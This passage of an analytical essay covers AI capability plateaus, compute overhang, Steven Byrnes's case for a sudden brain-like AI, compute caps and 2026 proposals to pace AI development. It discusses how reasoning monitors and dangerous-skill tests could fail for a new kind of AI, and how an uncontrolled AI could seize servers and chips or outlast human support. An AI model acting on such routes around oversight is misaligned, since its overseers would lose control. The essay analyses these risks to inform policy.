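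Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions for defence to eventually gain the advantage look hard to meet for such attacks. Defenders would have to protect every point of attack, and full protection would have to reduce the attacker's chance of success at each one to almost zero. There are too many possible pathogens to develop a vaccine against each, and vaccines seldom protect everyone. Masks, clean air and universal DNA screening come closer to meeting the conditions because each works against many pathogens at once.

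For biology, the level at which AI capability plateaus therefore matters more than how fast AI gets cheaper. A plateau is more dangerous if AI or cheap automated laboratories can give beginners the practical skill they lack before countries have built vaccine factories and closed the gaps in screening.

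## What would happen if a plateau ended

A plateau could end if a researcher finds a new method, investors start paying for much larger models again, or governments lift a limit they have imposed. Unless AI has a permanent ceiling, a plateau only postpones the risk from superintelligence. The delay would give people years to prepare, but the next method would arrive when far more computing power was available.

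### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing capacity that already exists when someone finds a much better way to use it. During a plateau, companies would keep buying chips to run existing models for their customers, and the chips would keep getting better. If someone then discovered a method that got much more ability out of the same computing, its developer could rent chips already in service and start a huge training run within months. Without the overhang, the developer might need years to build enough data centres to use the method at full scale. The same chips could then run many copies of the new system.

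Suppose the world's AI chips have 100 units of capacity when a six-year plateau starts. If the capacity sold annually has been growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, about 60 of those units are less than a year old. Suppose also that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. If spending stays flat and no chips wear out, companies add 84 units in the first year, 118 in the second and 452 in the sixth. The world ends up with about 1,470 units, 15 times as many as at the start.

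Any new method could use that capacity but might not benefit from improvements to the old one. If language models became three times as efficient each year, each chip would do 729 times as much with them after six years. Better ways to schedule work on chips would probably help a new method too. But a small model distilled from a large one, or a technique that shortens a model's reasoning, might be useless for building a different kind of system.

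| Spending on chips during the plateau | Capacity after six years, available to any method | Effective capacity for the old method |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 14% a year | 26 times the start | About 19,000 times |
| Stays flat | 15 times | About 11,000 times |
| Falls by 90% at once and stays there | 2.4 times | About 1,700 times |
| Stops completely | No increase | 729 times |

A collapse in investment would therefore remove most of the overhang. If the original chips also wore out within six years, the 90% cut would leave only 1.4 times the starting capacity. The figures in the last column are probably too high for a collapse, because research budgets would shrink too. A crash could still help a newcomer with a new method, since bankrupt companies might rent out their chips very cheaply.

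If each tenfold increase in compute adds about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 15-fold overhang would add about 16 points, or a little over a year of progress at the recent pace. A developer that also used ten times the usual share of the world's chips for its training run would gain another 14 points. A new method might gain a very different number of points from the same increase in compute, so the size of the jump would depend mostly on how much better the method was.

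### Byrnes's case for a sudden end

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence. He expects the next method, a kind of AI closer to the human brain, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years.

Byrnes argues that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple because the human genome is small. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. These models get most of their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them existing knowledge but no clear way to go beyond it. Children do more than imitate. When they grow up without exposure to a grammatical language, they create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

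A system that learned this way would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes therefore expects most of the difficulty to come before the system looks useful. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. Researchers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, so tens of thousands of people and organisations could build one.

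On these assumptions, training the first system would not require the overhang, but the overhang would determine how many copies could run afterwards. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies. He thinks these copies could soon keep themselves running without people, in which case a hostile AI would not need to keep humanity alive to maintain its power stations.

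One objection is that companies have spent billions on AI and would have found such a method if it existed. Byrnes replies that simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes come surprisingly late. He also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a $1 million prize, might turn out to have a simple proof. That comparison now works against him because the first proof was enormous and Claude did much of the work, whereas Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools in the same class as a search engine.

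The theorems of 2026 also weaken Byrnes's claim that language models have a ceiling near existing human knowledge. Developers now train them with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Byrnes believes this will not be enough, but he doesn't argue for it in the essay. But proving theorems does not show that AI could pass his own test of general intelligence, which is to found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

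Others object that new methods usually start out weak and improve through many small steps, which would give some warning. Byrnes answers that slow progress requires a bottleneck that takes years to remove but still lets the AI do impressive things in the meantime, and he can't think of one. One candidate is that the brain may depend on many parts that researchers would have to discover separately. Another is that even a simple design can take a lot of trial and error to get working. Several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design, but they share the general approach that Byrnes thinks is wrong.

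His numbers are guesses that rest heavily on his view of what the brain computes. A method ten or a hundred times as efficient as today's is more plausible, and with an overhang it could still cause a sudden jump. Falling costs would also let more people search for such a method. A training run that used roughly as much computation as a human brain does while growing up, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025. Six years of better hardware alone would reduce that to about $27,000, which many university groups could afford.

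### What would carry over to a new kind of AI

A plateau delays superintelligence, but the delay reduces the risk from superintelligence only if people use the time for work that still applies to the next kind of AI. Patched software, DNA screening and vaccine factories would protect people whatever kind of AI an attacker used. Inspectors, systems for reporting incidents and agreements between governments would also remain useful, as long as the rules behind them were not written only for language models.

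Much alignment research would be harder to apply to a new kind of system. Developers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, and a new system might not reason in words. Tools for finding concepts inside a transformer might need rebuilding. Byrnes adds that a system that keeps learning while in use could fail a test for a dangerous skill and acquire the skill later.

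Mathematical guarantees might carry over better to smarter systems. In *Compute accounting technical details*, an excerpt from a longer essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre supports designing programs so that people can prove certain things about them, such as that a human can shut them down. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties. A plateau would make it cheap to have AI write the proofs, which today's systems are unusually good at. But somebody would still have to state mathematically what safe behaviour means for a system smarter than people, and this may be harder than writing the proof.

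Byrnes wants researchers to prepare for brain-like AI by studying brains before such AI looks relevant. He doubts they could wait for the new AI to help, because once it was good enough at alignment research, building a superintelligence would be much easier for it.

Widespread use of cheap AI might make the end of a plateau safer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI could use up the opportunities an uncontrolled AI would need to grow quickly, such as unprotected servers, idle chips and easy profits. Byrnes replies that a superintelligence would see opportunities that weaker systems had missed. That is probably true, but if the new AI took months to become superintelligent, secure computers and expensive chips could slow it down while it was still weak.

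Long experience with harmless AI could also make people careless. During a plateau, companies and governments would learn which jobs they could trust existing systems with. If they then put a new kind of AI into the same jobs, they might give it the same access, even though only the old systems had a record of using it safely.

### Why a fixed cap loosens every year

Governments could also impose a plateau. Aguirre proposes a worldwide limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, to keep AI's general ability near the human level. He counts the compute used to train a teacher model toward the total for any model distilled from it, so a developer could not use distillation to get under the limit.

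But a fixed cap on compute permits more capable models each year. If methods improve threefold a year, 10²⁷ operations achieve as much after six years as 729 times that number would have at the start. To hold ability constant, the cap after *t* years would have to be

cap = 10²⁷ ÷ 3^*t*

The table assumes that a training run at the original limit costs $1 billion and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year.

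| Years | Effective compute a fixed cap allows | Cap that would hold ability constant | Cost of a run at the falling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the start | 10²⁷ operations | $1 billion |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $57 million |
| 4 | 81 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $3.2 million |
| 6 | 729 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | $182,000 |

Aguirre would allow an international agency to lower the cap as algorithms improve. The agency would have to know how quickly algorithms were improving, but developers keep their best methods secret. If it assumed 2.5-fold a year and the true rate was threefold, after six years the cap would allow three times as much effective compute as intended. Enforcement would also get harder. At first only a few companies could afford to break the rule, but by the sixth year anyone with $182,000 could. Aguirre wants developers to register runs above 10²⁵ operations, but the cap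 would drop below that level after little more than four years, and a run could then exceed the cap without having to be registered.

A falling cap would also create a much larger overhang than a technical ceiling would. Developers would already know how to use the extra chips, so the efficiency gains would carry over along with the hardware. If chip spending stayed flat and someone broke the cap after six years, the largest training run could suddenly use about 11,000 times as much effective compute. That is worth about 56 index points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Under a fixed cap, about 40 of those points would have arrived gradually, so capabilities would not have plateaued. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting the number of chips as well, and by raising the cap in small steps if they decided to end it.

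No compute cap under discussion would stop the kind of AI that Byrnes fears. He expects it to need a thousandth of the compute used to train 2022's language models. That would be about 2 × 10²² operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year. A cap that started at 10²⁷ operations and fell by two-thirds each year would take almost ten years to get that low. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace them, because those researchers can present their work as the safer alternative.

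### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, want the option to buy time but do not ask for an immediate slowdown. They want this option because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes.

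In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The last part would block companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian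 states might build the technology first.

Under Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

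The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each new generation of models hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if the world is six model generations away from losing control, six such waits would delay that by only 84 days. Even that figure assumes that all progress stops during each wait, but people and older models would keep working. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait delays progress by only about two days, and six waits delay it by about two weeks. By the same arithmetic, a 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days.

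Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) supports several of Amodei's legal proposals but objects to the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes a leading company with good safety practices will push others to copy them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are still far from good enough, and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the most restrictive of the proposals. Their bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence worldwide. Some employees of AI companies support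 it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition is closer to AGI than to Genewein and colleagues' much higher bar, so the ban could impose a plateau not far above today's systems.

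Because the ban and Amodei's capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, they would not loosen as methods improved. But a developer often cannot know what a model can do until after training it, so regulators would need to test models from everyone able to reach the limit. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and during a plateau with falling costs, more companies would reach that level every year. The Sanders and Casar agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but destroying it would work only if nobody had already copied it.
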